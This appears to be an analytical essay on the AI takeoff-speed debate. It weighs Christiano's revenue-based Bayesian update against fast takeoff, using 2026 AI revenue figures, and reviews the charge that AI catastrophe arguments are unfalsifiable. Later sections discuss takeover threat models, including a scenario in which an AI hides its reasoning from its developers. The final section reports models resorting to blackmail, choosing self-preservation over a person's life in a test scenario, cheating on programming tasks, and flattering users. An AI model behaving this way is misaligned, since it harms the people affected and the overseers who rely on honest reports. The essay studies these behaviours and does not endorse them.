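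Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff takes years to test. An economy must grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years, while one that doubles in 25 years grows by less than 3 percent a year. If growth jumped to 19 percent tomorrow, economists would still have to wait four years before it met the definition. Growth statistics might never register a fast takeoff, as one commenter suspected, because "the metric will be obsolete before the data is collected".

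So Scholl is right that the definition does not yet settle whether takeoff is fast or slow. But there can still be evidence on the question. Christiano has put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30 percent. That estimate should rise well before anyone can observe a doubling if AI keeps getting more capable and the economy hardly responds, and it should fall if AI begins to transform the economy.

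### What the argument protects

The threshold argument is strongest for premises 4 and 5, that the leader gains faster than rivals can copy and that the gap becomes a decisive strategic advantage. Both describe AI above the threshold, so a close race between companies whose systems still depend on human researchers is compatible with either premise. Similarly, 11 percent extra output is compatible with anything that might happen once r exceeds 1.

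It does not apply to premises 1 and 2, which concern who builds the first self-improving AI and what the economy looks like beforehand. It also does not apply to the chart, at least as Yudkowsky now reads it, since he accepted that the AI of 2025 had shown he was wrong about the crossing. In 2008 he had also said that it would count somewhat against him if an AI that still could not improve itself rose smoothly to the level of an average human. He would have had no reason to say so if he thought only events after the trigger could test his theory.

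The claim that the old dispute was never about the years before takeoff is hard to accept. Christiano, one of its main participants, wrote in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before there is a superintelligent AI, not after. He expected that weaker AI would already have made everything "crazy" by then, and he said his opponents pictured a world much like 2018 in which someone was about to get a decisive strategic advantage. That is one side's description of the other, but Yudkowsky had a chance to dispute it in September 2021, when he and Christiano discussed the essay after Yudkowsky had commented on it passage by passage.

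The calm also has limits, because if r rises gradually, people will notice the approach long before AI can continue without them. In the series above, AI multiplies the researchers' output fivefold at r = 0.8, tenfold at 0.9 and a hundredfold at 0.99, all below the threshold. Only a sudden jump in r, such as from 0.3 to 1.1, would preserve the calm until the threshold. One LessWrong commenter found it hard to imagine that "things suddenly go Foom" when AI goes from automating 99.99 percent of a researcher's work to automating all of it. If the automated part takes no time, a researcher at 99.99 percent already works 10,000 times as fast as before.

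Anyone who believes in the threshold therefore needs a reason to expect a jump. Byrnes has one, because he thinks the missing ability will come from a different kind of AI. If steadily better LLMs cross the threshold instead, the theory should predict that AI research will visibly speed up first, and measurements of that research could refute the theory.

### The price of silence

If fast takeoff makes no prediction about the present, then the present can't support it either. The observer who would have dropped to 23 percent after large earnings would have risen to 73 percent after small ones, because the odds would have moved to 0.54:0.20. On Byrnes's position, neither result would change the observer's estimate.

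Not everyone who calls the forecast untested has accepted this. The commenter who had made the point many times before was also willing to bet, at odds of two to one, that Christiano's slow takeoff would not happen. The commenter reasoned that developers were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value, so it would probably become extremely powerful before it transformed much. This argument treats AI's weak economic effects so far as evidence for a fast takeoff, so strong effects would have to count as evidence against one.

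Another participant credited Yudkowsky's chart with a success because today's best models have nearly the same basic design as much weaker ones. This resembles the small difference he assumed between Einstein and the village idiot, and the participant thought Hanson would have found the similarity in design surprising in 2008. The point may be fair, but only if Yudkowsky's theory applied to AI systems that don't yet improve themselves. If it did, the five years that AI took to cross the human range should also count when judging his theory.

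Byrnes is more consistent, but Christiano pointed out a weakness in his position. Whatever LLMs learn to do, someone can say afterward that it wasn't real thinking, and Christiano expected that people could keep saying so "up through the end of days, if you are shameless enough". Byrnes partly guarded against this by saying in advance that he thought LLMs lacked the ability to invent useful concepts that no human has had, learn them permanently, and build on them repeatedly without going astray. If an LLM did that and no fast takeoff followed, his prediction would have failed.

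## The case that useful AI before takeoff already counts against the forecast

Christiano believed that AI's earnings already counted against fast takeoff, and in 2023 he posted a calculation that tried to estimate by how much. Byrnes was responding to this calculation when he argued that fast takeoff makes no prediction about those earnings. The calculation bears on premise 2, that AI changes the economy little before it starts improving itself, and it can be done before the trigger occurs.

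### Christiano's calculation

Most people in the debate agree that growth will become explosive at some point, so Christiano asked how much AI would earn before then. On the slow view, general AI systems bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth starts, and their eventual automation of the whole economy looks like the continuation of an old trend. On the fast view, they bring in less. Christiano didn't know how much less, so he gave a range from $10 million a year, which he associated with "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, a little below the slow view's prediction.

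That range covers six tenfold steps. Christiano spread the fast view's probability evenly over them, so there is one chance in six that explosive growth begins while AI earns between $10 million and $100 million, one in six that it begins between $100 million and $1 billion, and so on. If AI earns R dollars a year and explosive growth has not begun, the share of the fast view's probability that is already used up is

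f = log10(R / $10 million) / 6

Under the fast view, the probability that AI would earn this much without a takeoff was therefore only 1 − f. Since this outcome is practically certain under the slow view, observing it multiplies the odds of slow takeoff by 1/(1 − f).

Christiano guessed that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That is two tenfold steps up from $10 million, so f is 1/3 and the factor is 3/2. The factor rises to 2 at $10 billion, 3 at $100 billion, and 6 at $1 trillion. It rises faster with each step because each step removes a sixth of the original probability, which is a growing share of what remains.

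He compared the two views to two people who disagree about when the world will end. Suppose Alice is sure it will end on December 31, and Bob thinks it is equally likely to end on any day of the year. If the world is still there at the end of June, Alice gave that a probability of 100 percent and Bob gave it 50 percent, so the odds have shifted by a factor of two in Alice's favor. No single day contradicted Bob, but a view that allows anything until the last moment steadily becomes less likely relative to one that predicted what happened.

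Christiano anticipated the complaint that no evidence of this kind could ever support fast takeoff, and answered that this was just how it is. An early takeoff would support it, though. Suppose an observer started with even odds on fast and slow takeoff, and now that AI earns $100 billion, she gives fast takeoff a 25 percent chance. Half of that probability is on explosive growth beginning before AI earns $1 trillion, so she should give that outcome a 12.5 percent chance. If it happens, she has to abandon the slow view entirely. If AI reaches $1 trillion without explosive growth, her probability of fast takeoff drops to about 14 percent.

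This works like a penalty for a missed date, but with dollars in place of years. One participant in the discussion thought it was only that. On this view, Yudkowsky had believed AGI might have arrived by now and Christiano had not, so Christiano gained a factor of about 1.5, as did everyone who thinks AGI is impossible. Christiano more or less accepted this, provided that "now" meant a level of revenue, since he wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about dates. As he saw it, Yudkowsky expected weak AI to have very little impact, so every increase in that impact was evidence against him. The remark about skeptics is fair, though, because the factor favors slow takeoff over fast takeoff but isn't evidence that there will be a takeoff.

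### The figures for 2026

In 2023 Christiano thought AI was on track to earn $10 billion within two or three years, or sooner. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since passed that mark by itself. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

More recent figures are run rates, meaning current revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion on October 31, 2026, in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The latest figure for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets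 in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The two run rates total about $131 billion, which makes f about 0.69 and the factor about 3.2.

The OpenAI figure is the less certain of the two. In late September, Mills's *Scoop* (2026), in Axios, put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. Reuters could not verify the Journal's report but had its own source for $50 billion in September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The lower figure also fits better with the revenue OpenAI booked in the third quarter, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives as $10 billion, or $40 billion over a year.

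The choice hardly affects the result. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) reported a run rate of $65 billion or more for Anthropic at the end of July. Adding the $70 billion to that gives about $135 billion, and the factor is again 3.2. Even large errors in the total change the factor little, because the scale is logarithmic. If the true total were half of $131 billion, the factor would be 2.7, and if it were double, 3.8.

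This tolerance is useful because the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news article. The total also leaves out Google, Meta and every other developer. A run rate can also overstate annual revenue. OpenAI's adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a good month is multiplied by twelve. The two companies' booked revenue for the third quarter was about $27 billion, and multiplying that by four gives $108 billion and a factor just over 3.

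Christiano suspected that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, since big technology companies may use much of their AI internally and never sell it. The third-quarter losses in the Russian article, $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic, imply that the two companies together spent about $38 billion that quarter. At that rate they would spend $154 billion a year, which gives a factor of 3.3.

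### How much depends on the range

The result depends much more on the range than on the revenue. Christiano chose the range on behalf of people who had not agreed to it, and other ranges give very different results for the same revenue of $131 billion.

| Revenue range over which the fast view spreads its probability | Factor in favor of slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 |
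| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1.1 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 |

Christiano himself offered the higher ceiling, $100 trillion, as a concession. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to a World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so this ceiling allows for a fast takeoff even after AI has grown nearly as large as today's economy.

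Byrnes objected to the bottom of the range. He put the translation industry at $60 billion a year and noted that tourists had been using crude machine translation since the 1990s. He thought no reasonable person would have predicted that AI short of AGI could never earn $1 billion. In his view, Christiano's theory deserved credit only for its controversial prediction, that AI would become a $100 trillion industry, and not for the obvious one, that it would become a billion-dollar industry. He admitted he was guessing what people used to find obvious and had not checked what they said.

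Starting the scale at $1 billion lowers the factor from 3.2 to 2.1. The difference is exactly the 3/2 that Christiano had claimed by 2023, because 1.5 × 2.1 is 3.2. So if Byrnes is right, Christiano has to give up what he had gained by the time of their exchange, but he keeps everything since. (For the same reason, nobody should multiply the 3/2 from 2023 by the 3.2 from 2026. The later factor already contains the earlier one.)

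In 2023 Byrnes could also say that $1 billion was tiny beside an information technology industry worth more than $1 trillion a year. AI revenue is now more than twice his figure for the translation industry. To cancel the update again, someone would have to show that believers in fast takeoff already expected an AI industry of about $100 billion, and Yudkowsky's remarks from 2021 make that hard. He said that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had very few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations, which he considered "economically almost worthless". Christiano replied that GPT-3's main problem was that it was still dumb, and that covering every case mattered much less. The models that now bring in $131 billion are far better than GPT-3 but still make mistakes, so Christiano looks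 right on this narrow point. However, Yudkowsky was talking about one early system, and he set no limit on what its successors could earn.

The last row of the table describes someone who always expected AI to earn up to $1 trillion before takeoff and put all the doubt above that level. Nothing so far counts against this person's view. Christiano granted that a view could have this shape, with the whole update falling between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but he asked what principle would allow AI to earn $1 trillion before takeoff but not $10 trillion. Without such a principle, the choice looks like a way to avoid updating, and it only delays the update. With all its probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the fast view would lose a factor of 2 if AI earned $3.2 trillion before takeoff, and a factor of 3.3 if it earned $5 trillion.

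### Which AI systems count

All these figures are relevant only if the money comes from the right kind of AI. Christiano counted large, general systems built with deep learning, which means neural networks trained on data. He thought the class should contain systems that benefit strongly from scale, so that doubling the computing power more than doubles the economic value, but he acknowledged that people could dispute where to draw the line. Byrnes excluded language models, so he did not count their revenue.

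Another participant gave what may be the best explanation of why revenue did not impress Yudkowsky. Suppose someone believes there are two kinds of thinking, a weak kind that levels off and a strong kind that keeps getting more general. That person might be surprised by how much money weak thinking can make, but would give up the distinction only after seeing a language model do something that requires strong thinking. On this account, Yudkowsky had become less certain about the economic value of weak AI but no less certain that there are two kinds of thinking.

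Christiano asked why people were so confident in the divide. He had seen only vague descriptions of it, and he wanted a list of tasks that language models would never manage. It had not been obvious to him beforehand that a system trained to imitate human behavior could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers, and he thought these abilities had generally surprised people who believed in the divide too. If AI became more useful every year, he would grow more skeptical of any deep divide.

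Byrnes agreed that anyone who had not expected language models to be so capable should change their views, but he didn't see what more they could learn from the revenue after that. His objection holds if earnings follow automatically from abilities, because counting both would then count the same evidence twice. It fails to the extent that very capable systems can earn little or mediocre ones can earn a lot.

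An observer who can't decide whether language models belong to the class can split her probability for fast takeoff. Suppose she puts half on versions in which they belong and half on versions like Byrnes's, in which their revenue is irrelevant. The present revenue had a probability of about 0.31 under the first half, and the second half counts as 1 because the revenue is no evidence against it. The average is 0.66, so the factor in favor of slow takeoff is about 1.5 instead of 3.2. Her split within fast takeoff also shifts, from even to roughly three to one in favor of Byrnes's version. As revenue grows, fast takeoff therefore depends more and more on the claim that language models are not on the path to the AI that would take off. That claim has become harder to defend as the revenue has come from more difficult work. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code, a tool that writes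 software, and writing software is much closer to AI research than translating menus is.

### How far an observer should move

A factor of 3.2 is modest. It would lower an initial 60 percent chance of fast takeoff to 32 percent, a 90 percent chance to 74 percent, and a 99.9 percent chance to 99.7 percent.

The participant who had described the two kinds of thinking emphasized this point. Christiano had estimated that the progress of deep learning favored a related claim, that scaling it up would soon transform the world, by more than a factor of 4, and he had raised his probability for that claim from 25 to 50 percent. The participant didn't dispute the numbers but could not see why they justified scolding Yudkowsky. He could accept an update of that size and still consider fast takeoff the most likely outcome, as he had before.

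Christiano answered that evidence in a messy field normally favors one realistic view over another by a factor of about two at most. Ten such factors would move someone from 99.9 percent confidence to 50, so he thought people should not ignore a couple of them every few years. He did not object to people still finding fast takeoff more plausible, but he complained that they neither stated their view in a testable form nor admitted that some evidence had gone against it.

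Both sides are right about different things. The revenue is far too weak as evidence to refute fast takeoff, and someone with strong independent reasons can still believe in it. But a believer whose confidence has not changed at all needs to say which row of the table describes their view, and preferably to have said so before the revenue came in.

### The slow view's own test

The slow view also faces a test, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Neither doubling has happened. AI revenue of $131 billion is about 0.11 percent of world output, and it would have to grow 76-fold to reach $10 trillion, the low end of the "tens of trillions" that Christiano expected. The premise that AI changes the economy little before takeoff has therefore failed in its basement version but still holds at the scale of the world economy.

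When Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in September 2021, he was glad to take the other side of the test, as long as an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days would count as the one-year doubling. He expected growth to continue at about 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly died. He thought almost nothing could push world output off its trend, because it is the sum of so many activities, each with its own bottlenecks. For instance, researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference.

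In another conversation with Christiano a week later, Yudkowsky said that if countries had open borders and far fewer restrictions on housing and medicine, it was very plausible that world output would double before AGI had a strong effect on it, though maybe not within four years. Slow growth is therefore weaker evidence for his theory of intelligence than it may appear. If regulation keeps output on trend, ordinary growth up to the takeoff would show that he understood institutions, and someone could share his view of institutions while rejecting everything he believes about self-improvement.

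Christiano uses a simple model to show how close the test could be. Suppose AI and people are perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces, and AI's output triples every year. If people produce 1 unit a year, total output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced 1/81 as much as people, so the total was about 1.01. It almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. Tripling is therefore roughly the boundary, and if AI's output grows more slowly, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

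If AI's output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces an eighth as much as people, and total output goes from 1.125 to 2.25 times what people produce. AI added only 12.5 percent to the economy in the four years before that, so no four-year doubling came first. In this model, rapid growth in AI revenue points toward a fast takeoff, whereas in the log-uniform calculation every extra dollar of revenue favors a slow one. The two results are compatible because the calculation depends on how much revenue AI has reached without a takeoff, and the model depends on how fast AI grows from there.

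Recent growth has been on both sides of the boundary. Anthropic's annual revenue rose more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports that the company's amended filing shows a slowdown in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by 47 percent over the quarter, which would still be nearly a fivefold rise in a year. In October, Anthropic's run rate went from about $71 billion to $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's run rate hardly moved between September and November. If it was flat in October, the two companies together grew at a rate of about 2.6-fold a year that month, just below the boundary. One month is weak evidence, and successful companies usually slow down as they get bigger. The model's outcome depends on how fast AI grows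 once it is a large part of the economy, and AI is nowhere near that size.

The model also leaves out complementarity, which means that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what they would produce separately. Christiano thinks this will slow takeoff considerably. In one form of it, AI may handle short tasks well long before it can handle long ones, and would need people for the rest. He saw perhaps a 30 percent chance that this form alone would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. His opponent in that discussion thought complementarity was small enough to ignore. He relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up part of a job helps only until the remaining part takes up most of the time. If people still have to do half the work, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed, so the large gains come only with full automation.

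By then Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as the doubling test defines it, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50. He put almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow, and gave a more abrupt takeoff a less than 10 percent chance. He also expected that some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how much value they assign to AI's own research. The test could therefore come out "fast" in a world that looks much more like Christiano's description than Yudkowsky's. That result would count against his forecast as he defined it, but only slightly against his broader picture of how AI develops.

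### Small for its abilities, large for its age

In 2026 Max H, a LessWrong user, started a short-form thread on whether the economy had borne out Yudkowsky or Christiano. Max H found AI's economic and social effects "surprisingly small" for systems so smart and easy to use, and counted this as a win for Yudkowsky's model of the world. A commenter disagreed, arguing that AI companies' revenue had reached about 0.4 percent of US output, had been tripling every year, and would probably become much larger before AI reached very high levels of capability. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky's model implied much lower revenue, and that Christiano, if told how capable the systems would be, would have guessed somewhat too high but not absurdly so.

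The commenter conceded that Christiano seemed to have expected more than $10 trillion in revenue before any AI could easily take over the world, and that this now looked unlikely, though possible. The commenter still thought more than $1 trillion was likely, and concluded that events were closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's on a log scale.

That comparison needs a number for Yudkowsky, and the commenter didn't provide one. If revenue stops at $1 trillion, Christiano's $10 trillion will be too high by a factor of 10. If Yudkowsky had expected $100 million, he would be too low by a factor of 10,000, and Christiano would win easily. If he had expected $100 billion, both would be off by a factor of 10.

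Max H replied that the effects were small relative to what AI could already do. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky's side had won. Max H thought that if people in 2021 had known about that result, and that the winning models would be general and widely available, everyone would have expected to know by now whether a four-year doubling was coming first. Max H found it surprising that the question was still open.

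The two were comparing revenue with different things. Revenue has grown enormously from the $1 billion of 2023, as Christiano said it would, but it is small relative to the abilities of the systems that earn it. On the slow view, abilities should also turn into money as AI improves. The log-uniform calculation has no term for ability, so it can't detect whether that fails to happen. If AI became able to take over the world while it was earning $1 trillion a year, the calculation would have favored the slow view by a factor of 6 until events refuted that view.

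## The charge that AI catastrophe arguments cannot be falsified, and the replies

Christiano complained that believers in fast takeoff rarely state their view in a form that anyone could test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the same complaint about the claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, as argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. According to the paper, the book argues that today's training methods produce AIs with preferences very different from human ones, and that such AIs will kill everyone as a side effect once they are more powerful than people. This forecast differs from the forecast of a decisive lead, but it is also conditional, with the arrival of superintelligence as its trigger.

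The three critics run Mechanize, a startup that works on automating labor by developing "virtual work environments", as its launch announcement describes them (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *You Better Mechanize*). The critics would lose a great deal if governments acted on the book's conclusion. Forum users have also suspected Yudkowsky and Soares of self-interest, since their salaries depend on donors who take the danger seriously. These interests don't affect whether either side's arguments are sound.

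### What the critics ask for

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory backed by evidence, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which they say would be unreasonable. They argue that a theory about the results of current training methods should have implications for the systems companies are training now, and they call a theory with none "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. According to the critics, whenever new evidence seemed to contradict the two men's theories, the men replied that the theories had always been compatible with it.

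Barnett had made a shorter version of the argument in 2024, in response to a strategy statement from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Several people there seemed to think that, without a global pause, AI had a more than 80 percent chance of wiping out humanity this century. Barnett put the chance below 20 percent. He argued that a model good enough to support such confidence should also yield novel predictions about the years before the disaster, and he knew of no major prediction that MIRI had gotten right in two decades.

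### Three complaints in one word

The word "unfalsifiable" covers three different complaints:

- **Emptiness:** no observation could ever count against the claim.
- **Lateness:** an observation could count against the claim, but only when it is too late to act on the result.
- **Rewording:** the claim's supporters change it after each observation so that it still fits.

A conditional forecast whose trigger has not yet occurred can still be falsifiable. "If self-improvement begins, one project will pull far ahead" would be false if self-improvement began and rivals kept up. The forecast becomes unfalsifiable only if someone defines the trigger by its result, for instance by refusing to call anything self-improvement until one project has pulled ahead.

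Such a conditional cannot be tested directly until its trigger occurs, and this delay is a real problem. It is worse for the book's forecast of extinction than for the forecast of a decisive lead, because nobody would be alive to confirm an extinction. Any living grader will therefore find the book's forecast either untested or wrong.

Conditional forecasts are easy to reword, though whether that happens depends on the forecaster. When the predicted outcome doesn't occur, the forecaster can say that the real trigger hasn't happened yet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock often heard this excuse from experts.

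Barnett and colleagues complain of both lateness and rewording. They say it doesn't matter whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always been too vague to be wrong, since the result is the same. But it matters a lot to a grader, who should count a reinterpreted claim as a miss because the original was testable and failed. A claim that was vague from the start can't be scored, so Yudkowsky and Soares deserve neither blame nor credit for it.

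One of the critics' claims also conflicts with their charge that the book's theory cannot be falsified. They wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that the theory "would most naturally predict" such plots. If it does, it has testable consequences for present systems, and the critics should instead argue that it is doing badly. The LessWrong commenter S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage, denied that the theory predicts such plots. S.K. argued that no existing AI can survive without people or take over the world, so even an AI with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying.

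### Predicting the end without the middle

Yudkowsky answers the complaint about lateness by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points along the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts normally get harder with distance. Others replied with counterexamples. Climate scientists can say something useful about 2100, even though meteorologists can't forecast the weather two months ahead. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody knows exactly when. And a person can be sure of losing to the chess program Stockfish without being able to guess any of its moves.

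Most of these examples support less than Yudkowsky needs. As another participant pointed out, a climate forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious without them. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its color, but she can say where in the sky it will appear before then. The theory about the atom can also be tested long before the hour is up. If the half-life is one minute, the atom has about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten minutes, so its survival for that long would be strong evidence against the theory. Barnett objected to the chess example because it assumes that humanity and AI are two players in a game that only one can win, and that the AI wants to win it.

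A theory of the endpoint therefore need not predict many of the things that happen along the way, but it should predict those its own mechanism affects. Byrnes in effect treated AI revenue as something his theory need not predict, like the color of the asteroid. That defense is legitimate if he can also name something his theory does predict, as a theory of the asteroid's path predicts its position in the sky. His list of abilities that he thought language models lacked was an attempt to do so.

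How late the test comes also depends on how sharp the transition is. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and they argue that safety methods developed on the weaker systems must work the first time on the stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum and place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody can simply switch it off but it can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time at such intermediate levels, where people can observe and correct problems.

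S.K. replied with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company's intermediate system works against its developers' intentions. The developers don't notice because the system no longer reasons in text they can read, and they find out only from its more dangerous successor. A scenario can show that warning signs might be missing, but not that they will be. Someone who expects a sharp transition can better explain the lack of early tests than someone who expects a gradual one, but needs evidence that the transition will be sharp.

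### What good behavior is worth

The book discounts friendly chatbots as evidence because companies trained them until they gave friendly answers. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's good behavior this way. A coworker who brings in cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but the poison theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

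A coworker who brings cookies is unlikely to be a poisoner, but the cookies hardly change the odds, because a poisoner would bring them too. People trust the coworker because they know from long experience that colleagues who bake are almost never murderers. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs more powerful than people, so the analogy does not settle the dispute over what odds to start from.

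In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky (2024) had already written a parable about this kind of argument. A spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, boasts that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144 percent of it. An "Epistemologist" answers that an honest fund and a fraud would both pay early investors. When he admits that the scheme isn't certain to collapse within the next two years, the spokesperson calls his theory unfalsifiable.

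Yudkowsky replies that a theory that is easy to refute is convenient to work with but no more likely to be true. For example, the theory that a coin always lands heads has an even chance of being wrong on the next toss, while no toss can refute the theory that the coin is fair. That is no reason to assume that every coin in the street always lands heads.

The example is correct, but a theory that no single observation can refute may still become less likely as evidence accumulates. Ten heads in a row would favor the theory that a coin always lands heads over the theory that it is fair by 1,024 to 1. The Ponzi scheme's survival is also evidence against fraud. Suppose a fraud has an even chance of collapsing in any two-year period and an honest fund never collapses. Each period without a collapse then doubles the odds that the fund is honest, which multiplies them by 32 after ten years. An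 observer who began 99 percent sure of fraud should then be about 76 percent sure.

Several readers objected that a competent empiricist would never side with the spokesperson, because she would compare the returns with those of ordinary investments, look up the history of financial fraud, and conclude from observation that this was a scam. The Epistemologist's case is persuasive largely because people have seen many Ponzi schemes collapse, but they have never seen a superintelligence. One reader offered the 2025 essay as an example of the spokesperson's reasoning. Another replied that Barnett and colleagues, unlike the spokesperson, accept that theories can predict the future but dispute what this particular theory implies.

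### Two theories that agree about the present

Another reply is that the charge applies equally to both sides. One participant in these debates illustrated this with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog also predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. That prediction distinguishes them from people who expect the fire to go out, but not from people who expect the fire to grow and the dog to survive. These two groups disagree only about the dog, and neither has made a prediction about it that could fail before the end, so neither can accuse the other of being untestable.

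The logic is sound. The odds implied by an 80 percent chance of catastrophe are 16 times those implied by a 20 percent chance. If MIRI's model and Barnett's assign the same probabilities to everything that happens before superintelligence, nothing observed before then will reduce that factor.

For the same reason, being hard to test does not make a claim false. If nobody can test the claim that AI will kill everyone, nobody can test its denial either, and the difficulty can't be evidence against both. But it should limit confidence in either. Someone who starts at even odds needs arguments or evidence favoring one side by 99 to 1 to become 99 percent confident in it. Without relevant observations, that support has to come entirely from arguments. Barnett thinks the starting odds of catastrophe should be low, because past technologies have mostly turned out well. That is reasonable, but his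 opponents deny that superintelligence belongs in the same class as cars and electricity.

Another commenter argued that MIRI's theory must have been testable all along. The commenter reasoned that MIRI's researchers had grown more confident over the years, so they must have observed something that their theory made more likely, and the opposite observation should have made them less confident. The argument has a gap, since people can also become more confident by thinking of new arguments. But anyone who says that language models have made them more worried should be able to say what language models could have done to make them less worried.

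### Judging the argument by its premises

Some defenders say that demanding empirical evidence misses the point of a logical argument, which people can assess by examining its steps. Barnett and colleagues examine some of those steps in part of their essay. The book compares AI training to evolution, which gave humans tastes nobody would have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They conclude that training should give developers much closer control over what an AI ends up wanting.

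A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues disagreed, arguing that developers influence all those connections through a simple scoring formula and an update rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA. If so, the comparison with evolution might be closer than the critics think. People can debate this point before a superintelligence exists, and the outcome should affect how seriously they take the book.

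Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They identify four main ways humanity might survive. Progress may hit a scientific barrier, governments may ban dangerous research, powerful AIs may have harmless goals, or people may reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. A catastrophe requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues want skeptics to defend a particular one instead of just calling the other side speculative.

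Dividing up the argument makes skeptics state numbers as well. If each of four safeguards has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, a skeptic would have to be about 68 percent sure that each safeguard will hold if the earlier ones fail. This shows which probability the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't test anything.

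The paper also separates the risk of catastrophe from the forecast of a decisive lead. Cappelen and colleagues argue that millions of roughly human-level AIs that controlled much of the economy and weaponry could threaten humanity without any superintelligence. A close race between AI companies would not rule that out.

### The list of bad behavior

The charge that the book's theory has no consequences for existing systems is also too strong, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim it has some. In an online appendix, they list cases that they think fit a theory of "alien drives" and contradict the idea that it is easy to make AIs nice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario Anthropic had constructed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler",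 an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and some chatbot users developed delusions or killed themselves.

Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same list. They call all of this behavior rare and distinctly human, and say it fits "human drives" better than alien ones.

The two sides compare the alien theory with different rivals. Suppose such a list had an 80 percent chance of appearing if AIs have alien drives, 80 percent if they have human ones, and 20 percent if making them nice is easy. The list would then favor alien drives over easy niceness by four to one, but it would not help decide between alien and human drives. So Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about their comparison, and the critics could also be right that the list gives no support to "alien" in particular.

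S.K. looked for evidence to distinguish alien drives from human ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals, and S.K. says that two Claude models shared it and that nobody can easily explain it. Grok posed as Hitler after an instruction that only told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and almost no person would react that way. These examples are more useful than the original list because they are harder to explain as imitation of people, though S.K. picked them after the fact. S.K. and an EA Forum commenter also doubted that human drives would be reassuring, given what people have done with power.

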